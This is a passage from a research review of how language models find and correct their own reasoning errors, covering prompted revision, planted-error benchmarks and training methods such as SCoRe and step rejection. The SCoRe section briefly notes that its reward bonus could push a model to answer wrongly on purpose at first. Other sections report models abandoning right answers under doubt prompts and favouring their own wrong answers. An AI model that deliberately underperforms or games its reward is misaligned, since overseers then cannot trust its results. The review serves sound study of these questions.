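| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |

Across all 34 models, revision without guidance changed a model's average score by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. The first four models in the table are reasoning models, and they did only slightly better than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Some gains in individual subjects were larger, such as 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 in law.

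Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can repair faults but have trouble finding them. In a further test, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist, and its score after five turns rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. This supports their explanation but does not settle it. They wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a checklist may also tell the model what a good answer contains.

DeepSeek-R1 appeared to do less work in its later turns. It wrote about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn, and its reasoning contained far fewer phrases associated with checking and correction. By the third turn, it was mostly confirming its previous answer instead of trying a new approach. Its answers still got worse in that turn, with 19.1% of all checklist items going from met to unmet and only 8.1% going from unmet to met.

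CorrectBench found a similar result for DeepSeek-V3, which it counts as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1. Correction methods changed its scores little on most tests. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, improved considerably on most of them, but some of its initial scores were suspiciously low. For example, it solved only 19.9% of one set of programming problems, compared with 91.7% for DeepSeek-V3.

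Asking a strong reasoning model to review its answer can therefore still help, but usually by only a few points, and most clearly when the answer is easy to check. These experiments don't count errors that a model finds and fixes before finishing its first answer, so small gains don't mean that the model is poor at reviewing its work. More elaborate procedures may also be useful, since some systems that write mathematical proofs gain from repeated review.

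### Do the prompts create needless doubt?

A request to find problems with an answer implies that there are some, so a model trained to follow instructions may invent a fault to comply. On this view, the losses that Huang and colleagues measured come from the prompt and are weak evidence about whether the models can judge their own reasoning.

There is good evidence that asking a model to revise its finished answer can do harm. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), the earlier FlipFlop experiment showed that asking "Are you sure?" is enough to make models change their answers and lose accuracy. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the same failure in reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, and calls it self-doubt. A model can also change its answer only because it was asked to revise. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first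 clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Huang and colleagues tried to remove this pressure with more neutral prompts. In one, they told the model to "assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect". In another, they asked it to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. With the second prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. Llama 2 lost 4 points in the first round, compared with 18.5 with the "assume" prompt. The wording therefore accounts for much of the drop in accuracy, but none of the prompts raised accuracy.

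Doubt also does not explain why models repair so few wrong answers. If a prompt only made a model less confident, it should lead the model to change wrong answers as well as right ones, and some of the new answers should be correct. *Not One Belief* found that, on short factual questions, challenges that offered no new information turned right answers into wrong ones, but neither these challenges nor asking again corrected wrong answers. A model that does not know a fact cannot recover it by doubting its answer, though it can work through the steps of a reasoning problem again.

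Newer models differ greatly in how they respond to the same prompt. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asked "Are you sure?" after each answer. Gemini 3 Pro corrected 7 wrong answers and changed 2 right ones to wrong, so its total rose from 169 to 174. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 67. A result for one model and one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to another model, even one released at about the same time.

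Experiments need to vary the wording of the follow-up prompt to separate the effect of review from the effect of pressure. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by repeating "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" over nine turns. Such an experiment can measure whether a particular prompt makes a particular model more accurate, but it cannot rule out that another prompt would help. It also cannot show whether a model found its mistake or just solved the problem again. Experimenters can distinguish the two only by using traces in which they already know where the mistake is.

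## Experiments with errors whose place is known

Researchers obtain reasoning traces with a known mistake in two ways. Some collect solutions that models have written and ask people to mark the first wrong step. Others take a trace and plant an error in it. Marked errors are ones a model actually made, but finding each one takes human time, and people must agree on where it is. Planted errors take little effort to make, and an experimenter can change one detail and keep everything else the same, but they may be errors the model would never make.

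### Finding an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 traces that the model PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task. For four of these, at least three people read each trace and marked the first wrong step. A program marked most traces of the fifth task, which was to close nested brackets in the right order. The errors were plain, and the people agreed almost perfectly. In one trace, PaLM 2 had to sort four words, but its fourth step left out "hypochlorite". The final answer included the word again and was correct.

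Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly for 52.9% of the traces. Asking about each step separately helped models find errors, but it also led them to report errors more often in traces that had none, perhaps because each question is another chance to report one.

PaLM 2 gave the right response for less than 25% of its own traces. To see whether it could repair errors that it couldn't find, Tyen and colleagues cut each trace just before the step marked as wrong. PaLM 2 wrote up to eight new versions of that step, the program kept one that differed from the original, and the model continued from there. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a step chosen at random.

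| Task | Repair rate, marked step | Repair rate, random step | Damage rate, marked step | Damage rate, random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the error's location raised the repair rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. But on every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so locating the error was not the only obstacle. The damage rates are rough because most tasks had only 45 traces with right answers.

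Newer models are much better at finding these errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the same test on several reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 scored between 83% and 92% on four of the tasks and 64% on word sorting. The paper compares these results with GPT-4's scores of 17% to 62%, which come from asking for a single verdict on the whole trace. GPT-4 could do better when it reasoned about each step, reaching 90.7% on tracking swapped objects, close to o3's 92.0%. Two versions of the same Qwen3 model give a fairer comparison. The reasoning version scored 50.8% on word sorting and the ordinary version 2.8%, but on arithmetic they were almost equal, at 76.4% and 76.0%.

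### Harder solutions to check

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind for mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error, and a solution entered the test only if three of at most five experts agreed. This rule excluded about 30% of the solutions, which may include some of the hardest to judge.

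The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for identifying the exact step with the error in flawed solutions and one for approving correct solutions. A model that approves everything therefore scores zero. In the first results, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9. The best process verifier, a model trained on steps that people had labelled, reached 56.5.

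Scores for process verifiers have since risen. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists one with an average score of 78.3. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a method that tries to distinguish the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began. With four models, the method located the first error in 68–81% of the flawed school-level solutions and approved 91–95% of the sound ones. That corresponds to scores of about 79 to 87, still below the 93.2 that o1-mini reached on the same problems in 2024.

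A high score on this test does not carry over to harder proofs. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts marked every step in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at identifying the first error, Gemini 52.5 and Claude 39.3. The process verifier that averaged 78.3 on the older test scored 37.3 on this one, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

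The weaker models failed mainly because they approved almost every step. GPT-4.1 accepted about 80% of the flawed solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 about 41%, and GPT-5 at most about 14%, as calculated from the published scores for whole solutions.

The form of the request also affected scores. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to judge every step and took the first one it rejected as its answer, its score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models did worse with this method. Longer reasoning also raised the open model gpt-oss-20B's score for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote among several short reviews brought almost no gain.

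Pandit and colleagues also compared checking with solving. On most problems, each of the three models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that checking is easier. But if 60% of a model's steps are right, a reviewer that approves every step also judges 60% correctly. The result shows that the models did better than approving every step, but not that they could find most of their own errors.

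A model that writes proofs well may not be as good at checking them. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 made few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs but overlooked many such errors when it reviewed proofs. On one set of problems, GPT-5.5 scored 62.1% for writing proofs and GPT-5.2 scored 37.1%, but their F1 scores for judging proofs were almost the same, at 58.0 and 58.6 respectively.

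*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first error in a wrong solution even when given a correct one. Outside mathematics, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the first error in records of tool-using agents. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 16.8 points lower on GAIA, a set of complex tasks for assistants, than on HotpotQA.

### The same mistake as a model's own text and as a user's

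A model that misses an error in its own trace may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In Tsui's example, the mistake is "The answer is 3" in response to the question of what 1 + 1 is. The model corrected the mistake when it was in the user's message, but ended its reply without comment when the mistake was already there.

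Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's, so a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special reasoning training, tested on three sets of errors ranging from trivial slips to flawed mathematical solutions. Two commercial models also had large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

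Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors planted in its own output without the word and 79.3% with it. With the reasoning mode on, it recovered from 89.4%. The models therefore had much of the knowledge needed to correct the errors. But every trace in the test contained an error, so a model that doubted everything would also do well. Prompts that express doubt can make models abandon right answers, and the experiment can't show how often "Wait" would do this.

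Tsui argues that most models have this blind spot because they rarely see corrections during training. In five common collections of training examples, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 traces from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though most of the test was about mathematics and fewer than 2% of the traces were. This is good evidence that the model had lacked a habit of correcting errors rather than mathematical knowledge.

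Tsui acknowledges that the comparison can't separate whose error it is from where it stands in the conversation, because the model also begins a fresh reply when the error is the user's. Tsui also found a pattern in the internal activity of two small models that distinguished the two positions. Shifting the activity towards the "user" pattern made the models correct more of their own planted errors. "Wait" hardly changed the activity along this pattern, so it probably works in some other way.

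### Continuing from a corrupted trace

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict Tsui in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, where they report "robust" self-correction within a single response. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and then let the original model continue. In one case, the error changed a worker's overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times her normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then noted that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and corrected itself.

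Most attempts did not end so well. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for four of the models.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

A planted error in a model's own opening lowered accuracy by an average of 61.6 points across the models other than DeepSeek-R1. "Robust" fairly describes DeepSeek-R1, but for the others the study shows only that each model sometimes corrects itself, which is compatible with Tsui's blind spot. QwQ recovered far less often when another model had written the opening, which suggests that its checking depends on a familiar style.

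A model that reaches the right answer after a planted error has not necessarily noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the model corrects the error, carries it through to a wrong answer, or silently bypasses it and still gets the right answer. The model corrected the error in only 27% of the continuations.

The kind of error also matters. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models corrupted partial solutions to school mathematics problems, using 100 problems for each of five kinds of corruption. The solutions came with the problems rather than from the models.

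| Corruption | Example | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False calculation | "9 × 4 = 15" | 18.0 | 58 (Ministral 3B) |
| Changed units | 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds | 8.6 | 33 (Ministral 3B) |
| False claim by an authority | "The problem author thinks 40 + 5 = 4" | 2.8 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | The trace jumps to "Therefore, the answer is" | 2.2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) |
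| Irrelevant additions | Remarks about birth years | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) |

False calculations in the trace reduced the accuracy of the two smallest models by more than half. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not drop, and GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%. In one example, the trace gave 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini's response called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large's response also used 33 and included a promise to correct any mistakes, but did not identify the mistake.

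The losses from changed units are harder to interpret. The converted value is still true, and some questions don't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds may be correct but marked wrong. Extra scrutiny can also cause errors. After the false claim that 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B ignored the equation but reinterpreted the problem and got 60 instead of 45.

### Recovery, style and length in reasoning models

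von Recum and colleagues interrupted nine open reasoning models in the middle of their own traces. They used 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, along with smaller sets on science and logic. At five points in each trace, they made one of seven changes. Two were harmless, a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of the trace so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the start of an unrelated line of thought. The model then continued eight times from each altered trace, and von Recum and colleagues counted a success if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

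The models nearly always recovered. Larger ones did better, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones. Even after five wrong steps in a row, with some reasoning in between, the two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy. When one model continued another's trace, recovery depended most on the model that took over. QwQ-32B recovered in about 97% of cases when continuing the weakest model's traces, but the weakest model recovered in only about 67% of cases when continuing QwQ-32B's.

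Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although it was supposed to preserve the meaning. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. Paraphrasing cut this to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing an early part of the trace also shortened the whole trace by about 60% for most of the models compared. After the other changes, expressions of doubt increased for a few sentences and then returned to normal. The researchers conclude that doubt helps models recover. The paraphrase result supports this, but paraphrasing also changes other features of a text, and doubt was only slightly more common in the traces that succeeded.

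Models often needed longer reasoning to recover. For a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a wrong step lengthened the trace by 10%, an unrelated line of thought by 22% and the Wikipedia paragraph by 54%. In the smallest model, the Wikipedia paragraph made traces more than seven times as long.

Adding "Wait" helped these models much less than it helped Tsui's. On logic problems, it raised the success rate after a wrong step by less than one percentage point, because the models already questioned such steps without a prompt. The gain was large, at 20.5 points, only after an unrelated line of thought near the start of the trace.

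### Judging a model's own solutions and other models'

Several studies have one model judge its own solutions and those of other models. In the olympiad test, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also had more trouble spotting wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models'. GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's errors too, so the cause may be that Gemini's mistakes are harder to see, not that it favours its own work. All three models found Claude Sonnet 4's errors easiest to catch.

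Several models must judge the same errors to separate a model's bias towards its own answers from the difficulty of spotting the errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) does this with questions about medical images. Six models judged every wrong answer that any of them had given, so each approval was a false acceptance. The analysis accounted for differences in how often each model approves answers in general and how convincing its errors are. Each model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer that it had given itself.

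The bias extends to related models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how models review their own solutions, those of models in the same family and those of models in other families. Reviewers tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from models in the same family. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled those it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted, even when the two models came from different families. Strong reasoning models gained least from reviewing their own solutions and most from review by a model in another family.

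These results agree with the earlier finding that a second model catches errors that the first one misses. They seem to conflict with Tsui's finding that a model is more likely to correct its own error when the error is moved into the user's message, but both can be true. Moving the error may prompt the model to check it, but the model still checks with the same knowledge and tendencies that produced the error.

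### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Researchers usually plant errors in problems that the model can solve. von Recum and colleagues chose such problems so that any failure would come from the interruption. A model's own errors occur mostly on problems it finds hard, where it may not recognise the right step even if it looks for it. Reasoning models' near-perfect recovery from planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how many of their own errors they catch.

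Planted errors may also look out of place. A model would rarely write "9 × 4 = 15" itself, so it may easily reject the equation. Silver and colleagues say their inserted errors may have made recovery artificially simple, and suggest planting wrong continuations that the model rates as highly probable. They also inserted only small, local errors. A bad plan affects every later step, so planting one would better test whether a model can backtrack.

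Tsui's study also presented models with their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had written them, and the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. Models correct errors more readily when they appear as a user's, but they still missed the rest, either because they lacked the knowledge or because they did not use it. The 64.5% gap thus measures how correction of planted errors depends on whether they appear in the user's text or the model's own. Tsui warns against reading it as the rate at which models fail to correct themselves in use.

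Tests with marked errors avoid this problem, but most ask a model to review another model's work. Zheng and colleagues' test uses solutions from open models of 2024 and earlier, and Pandit and colleagues found that weaker models' errors are easier to catch. A high score on these older solutions may therefore overstate how well a current model would review its own solutions.

The difference between planted and real errors also matters when developers use planted errors for training. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into traces and trained models to recognise and correct them. This training brought no significant improvement, even on simple artificial tasks. The models were worse at correcting their own errors than planted ones, although the planted errors covered many of the same mistakes. Even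 when a model noticed its own error, it often repeated it.

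## Training models to correct themselves and to backtrack

Developers can train a model to correct its mistakes instead of prompting it to do so. The obvious method is to collect examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one, and train the model to imitate them. If the model's final answers then improve, it may have become better at correcting errors, or it may be making fewer errors on the first attempt.

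### Why imitating corrections falls short

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested imitation with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. After each answer, right or wrong, the model received the same message, which said that the solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. Before any training, this review lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

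To build training examples for STaR, the researchers sampled pairs of attempts from the model and kept those in which the second fixed the first. For Pair-SFT, they matched a wrong answer with a separate correct answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were correct, to teach the model to leave correct answers alone. The table includes the researchers' own method, SCoRe, for comparison. Its repair and damage rates are calculated from the published accuracies and changes.

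| Training | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

Where imitation helped, it mainly made the model change its answers less. Pair-SFT cut the damage rate from 30% to 7% but barely changed the repair rate. When right-to-right examples were added, the model stopped repairing or damaging any answers. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to write a good first answer and then leave it almost unchanged.

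Imitation also suffers from distribution shift because the errors in the examples differ from the ones the trained model makes. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, on code, Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success in repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model reviewed its own programs on a different test, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

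### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model practises on answers it has just written, but it does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can get as much reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer as by learning to correct its mistakes.

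SCoRe makes repetition less rewarding, in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second answer, and pays a penalty if its first answers drift from those of the original model. To earn more, it has to improve between the attempts.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) on the second. Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally greater than 1.

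If α is 2, the second answer scores 3 when it corrects a wrong answer, 1 when it keeps a right one, 0 when both are wrong, and −2 when it replaces a right one with a wrong one. This bonus could lead a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose, because over both attempts a correction scores 3 and two right answers score only 2. The mathematics results show no sign of this, since accuracy on the first attempt rose by 7.4 points.

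In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It computed 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On review, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which leaves the correct remainder, 3.

In 2024, SCoRe's 4.4-point gain between attempts was the first clearly positive result of its kind. On the code test, review raised the score from 52.4% to 64.6%. The models are now old, but researchers still use the method for comparison. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), for example, retrains it on newer data.

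The paper's headline gain in mathematics, 15.6 points, is the difference between the effect of review on accuracy before training (−11.2) and after it (+4.4). Much of that gain comes from the model no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe's final answers were 11.8 points more accurate than the original model's first answers, with 7.4 points coming from better first attempts and 4.4 from correction. The same model trained with reinforcement learning to answer only once reached 61.8%. SCoRe's second answers beat that by 2.6 points, or 13 problems, but required writing two solutions.

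Correction compares more favourably when both methods generate the same number of solutions. A majority vote among 32 separate answers per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 separate answers and correcting each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

### Putting mistakes into pretraining

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) added corrections to pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. They wanted the model to correct a mistake as soon as it made one, without being prompted.

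A program generated the training problems. Each one describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studios, and the solution computes them one at a time. The arithmetic uses only the integers from 0 to 22, so the calculations are easy and the difficulty is in ordering them. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on.

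Unlike the error-free data, the "retry" data contains solutions that sometimes name a quantity that cannot be computed yet, followed immediately by a marker that means "go back" and then by a valid step. The researchers varied the chance of such an error at each step, up to 50%. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on retry data saw fewer problems.

The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, accuracy rose from 78% for models trained on error-free data to about 94% for those trained on data with the highest rate of mistakes. Models trained with a 20% mistake rate still made few mistakes, backtracking fewer than 0.3 times on average in the solutions they got right. At any point in their training data, a correct step was much more likely than a mistake.

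Detecting mistakes was not enough to get this result. Ye and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of a model that had learned only from correct solutions. The detector was 99% accurate overall but caught only about 60% of the model's mistakes. When a program used it to discard flagged steps and sample new ones, accuracy on the hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Unlike a model trained on retry data, which learns what to write after a mistake, the program samples again at random.

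Adding corrections later also worked less well. The table gives accuracy on one set of the 23-operation problems, with retry data at the 20% rate.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free data only | 77.7% |
| Error-free data, then retry data with limited weight changes | 63–79% |
| Error-free data, then as much retry data again with full training | 88.3% |
| Retry data from the start | 91.6% |

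The second row covers LoRA, a common method that uses less compute and trains a small addition to the model's weights while leaving the weights themselves fixed. Full training on retry data worked, but it took twice as much compute in total as using retry data from the start. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections belong in pretraining. Tsui's results suggest that this conclusion is too strict for ordinary language models, since a few thousand traces were enough to make Llama 3.1 8B correct many more planted errors. However, that model's pretraining text may already have contained some corrections.

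Real mistakes with corrections are hard to collect, so the researchers also tried artificial ones. They took a later step from the same solution, inserted it too early, and put the "go back" marker after it. At the 20% rate, accuracy on the same problems was 91.0%, almost as high as with real mistakes. At 50%, it fell to 61.1%. Wu and colleagues got no significant gain from inserted errors, so the benefit may depend heavily on the task and on how the errors are made.

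The retry counts are the study's main evidence about where the gain came from. Up to 30% of the correct solutions could have included a retry, enough to account for the gain. But the counts cannot show how much of the gain came from models choosing the right step the first time.

### Searching and stepping back

In early prompted backtracking, an outside program managed the search, and the model needed no new training. *Tree of Thoughts* applied this to the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved only 4% of these games when it wrote out its reasoning in the usual way, according to *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023).

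In *Tree of Thoughts*, a model tries to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. It proposes several next calculations, then rates each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. The program continues from the most promising results and drops the others. For example, starting from 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model can calculate 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

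This greatly improved the results but required many model calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the total at roughly 280, with four calls for each of about 70 partial solutions. A later search method, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), solved 81% of 100 games using about 15,300 tokens on average, fewer than the original method needed.

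The model that Gandhi and colleagues trained on written searches needs no outside program. It plays Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. The model solved 51% of new games, even though only 57% of the searches it was trained on ended in a solution. A second model, which the researchers trained only on correct solutions, solved 26%. After further practice with feedback on whether its answers were right, the search model solved 36% of the games that the programs that generated its training data had failed to solve.

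That comparison favours the search model, which writes far more text for each game. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The backtracking model wrote one long search of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model wrote many short, independent solutions and counted as successful if any was right. The researchers measured computation in arithmetic operations, because each new token takes more of them as the text gets longer.

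On Countdown, the direct model won at every budget. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the backtracking model won. Qin and colleagues found several reasons for the difference:

- **Copied habits.** The backtracking model imitated the search program that had produced its training data, wasted steps included. The direct model found most of its solutions within ten attempts, far fewer than the search program needed.
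- **Unnecessary text.** When the researchers cut one intermediate step from the training searches, the backtracking model solved 124 of 200 games instead of 102, about as many as the direct model.
- **Depth.** A Countdown solution takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has about 60 cells to fill. Joining two Countdown games into one narrowed the direct model's lead and sometimes reversed it.

After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model's accuracy on Countdown rose to nearly 70%, well above the 57% of the search program it had first copied. The direct model became much better at its first attempt but began to repeat itself, so extra attempts helped less.

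The direct model's advantage also depended on an outside check to pick the right solution from its attempts. This is easy in Countdown, where a program can redo the arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the check with a majority vote, making many attempts worked little better than making one. The result is therefore weak evidence against backtracking on problems where answers are harder to check. The models were also tiny, with 17 million weights for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, and were trained only on these games.

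A model may also backtrack without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons in its internal activity. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, it settled on one option for several steps and then switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher on those questions, but the switching may not have caused the difference, and only 52% of the switches ended at the right answer.

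### Rejecting a step before it enters the trace

When a model backtracks in its written reasoning, its failed attempts stay in the context. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this with Self-Step Rejection, a method that scores each new step before the model builds on it. The method adds a gate to the model, a small set of extra weights that the system switches on only for scoring. If the score is too low, the system deletes the step and the model writes another from the same point. Unlike VGB, the system cannot undo a step it has accepted.

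To train the gate, the researchers needed examples of good and bad steps. They judged a partial solution by its recoverability, the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. They estimated this by having the model finish the partial solution up to 16 separate times and counting the right answers.

The natural way to label a step would be to compare recoverability just before and just after it. But most steps change it very little, and 16 continuations give only a rough estimate. In one trace, the average change was about 5 percentage points. When the probability is near 50%, reliably detecting a change of that size takes about

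2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

continuations from each of the two points. Here 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With 16 continuations, the researchers could distinguish only 2.3–24.0% of the differences between neighbouring points from chance, depending on the model. In that same trace, recoverability fell from 89% to 19% without a clear drop at any single step.

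The total loss is much easier to detect, so Xiong and colleagues compare each point with the start of the problem. If the model solves a problem in 80% of attempts, the method sets a barrier 30% lower, at 56%. Steps that leave recoverability clearly above 56% are labeled "accept", and the first step that leaves it clearly below is labeled "reject". Unclear steps get no label. Steps after the rejected one also get no label, because they may be sound but inherit earlier damage. "Clearly" means by more than one standard error, which is a fairly loose test, so some labels will be wrong. Problems that the model never solves provide no labels.

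The gate could score well on these labels by recognising hard problems or late steps. To prevent this, the researchers also trained it to rank alternative steps written from the same point. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the gate according to whether the final answer was right. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.5% without the ranking, to 60.0% without reinforcement learning, and to 57.1% when every step below the barrier counted as bad.

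The tests used 293 problems from five sets of competition mathematics. The table gives average accuracy and, in brackets, the number of tokens relative to a single solution.

| Model | Single solution | Random rejection | Learned rejection | Vote among eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% (1.14×) | 64.6% (1.21×) | 62.4% (8.11×) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% (1.26×) | 30.5% (1.40×) | 30.2% (8.06×) |
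| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% (1.14×) | 66.8% (1.28×) | 70.6% (7.34×) |

Learned rejection therefore raised scores by 5.4 to 10.1 points while using 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens. For two of the models, it matched or beat a vote that used several times as many tokens as it did.

This study separates correction from better first attempts more cleanly than the others. The weights that generate the steps never change, so the model cannot have learned to write better steps. Rejecting steps at random tests whether a second try alone improves results. With gpt-oss-20b, random rejection accounted for 3.6 of the 10.1 points gained, but with the other two models it accounted for none of the gain.

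Each "step" can be up to 2,048 tokens long, and Qwen3-14B used about nine per problem. With 256-token steps, accuracy was 54.7%, almost the same as without the gate. The gate can detect that a long passage has gone wrong, but these results do not show that it can find the faulty line.

### Writing the correction into the solution

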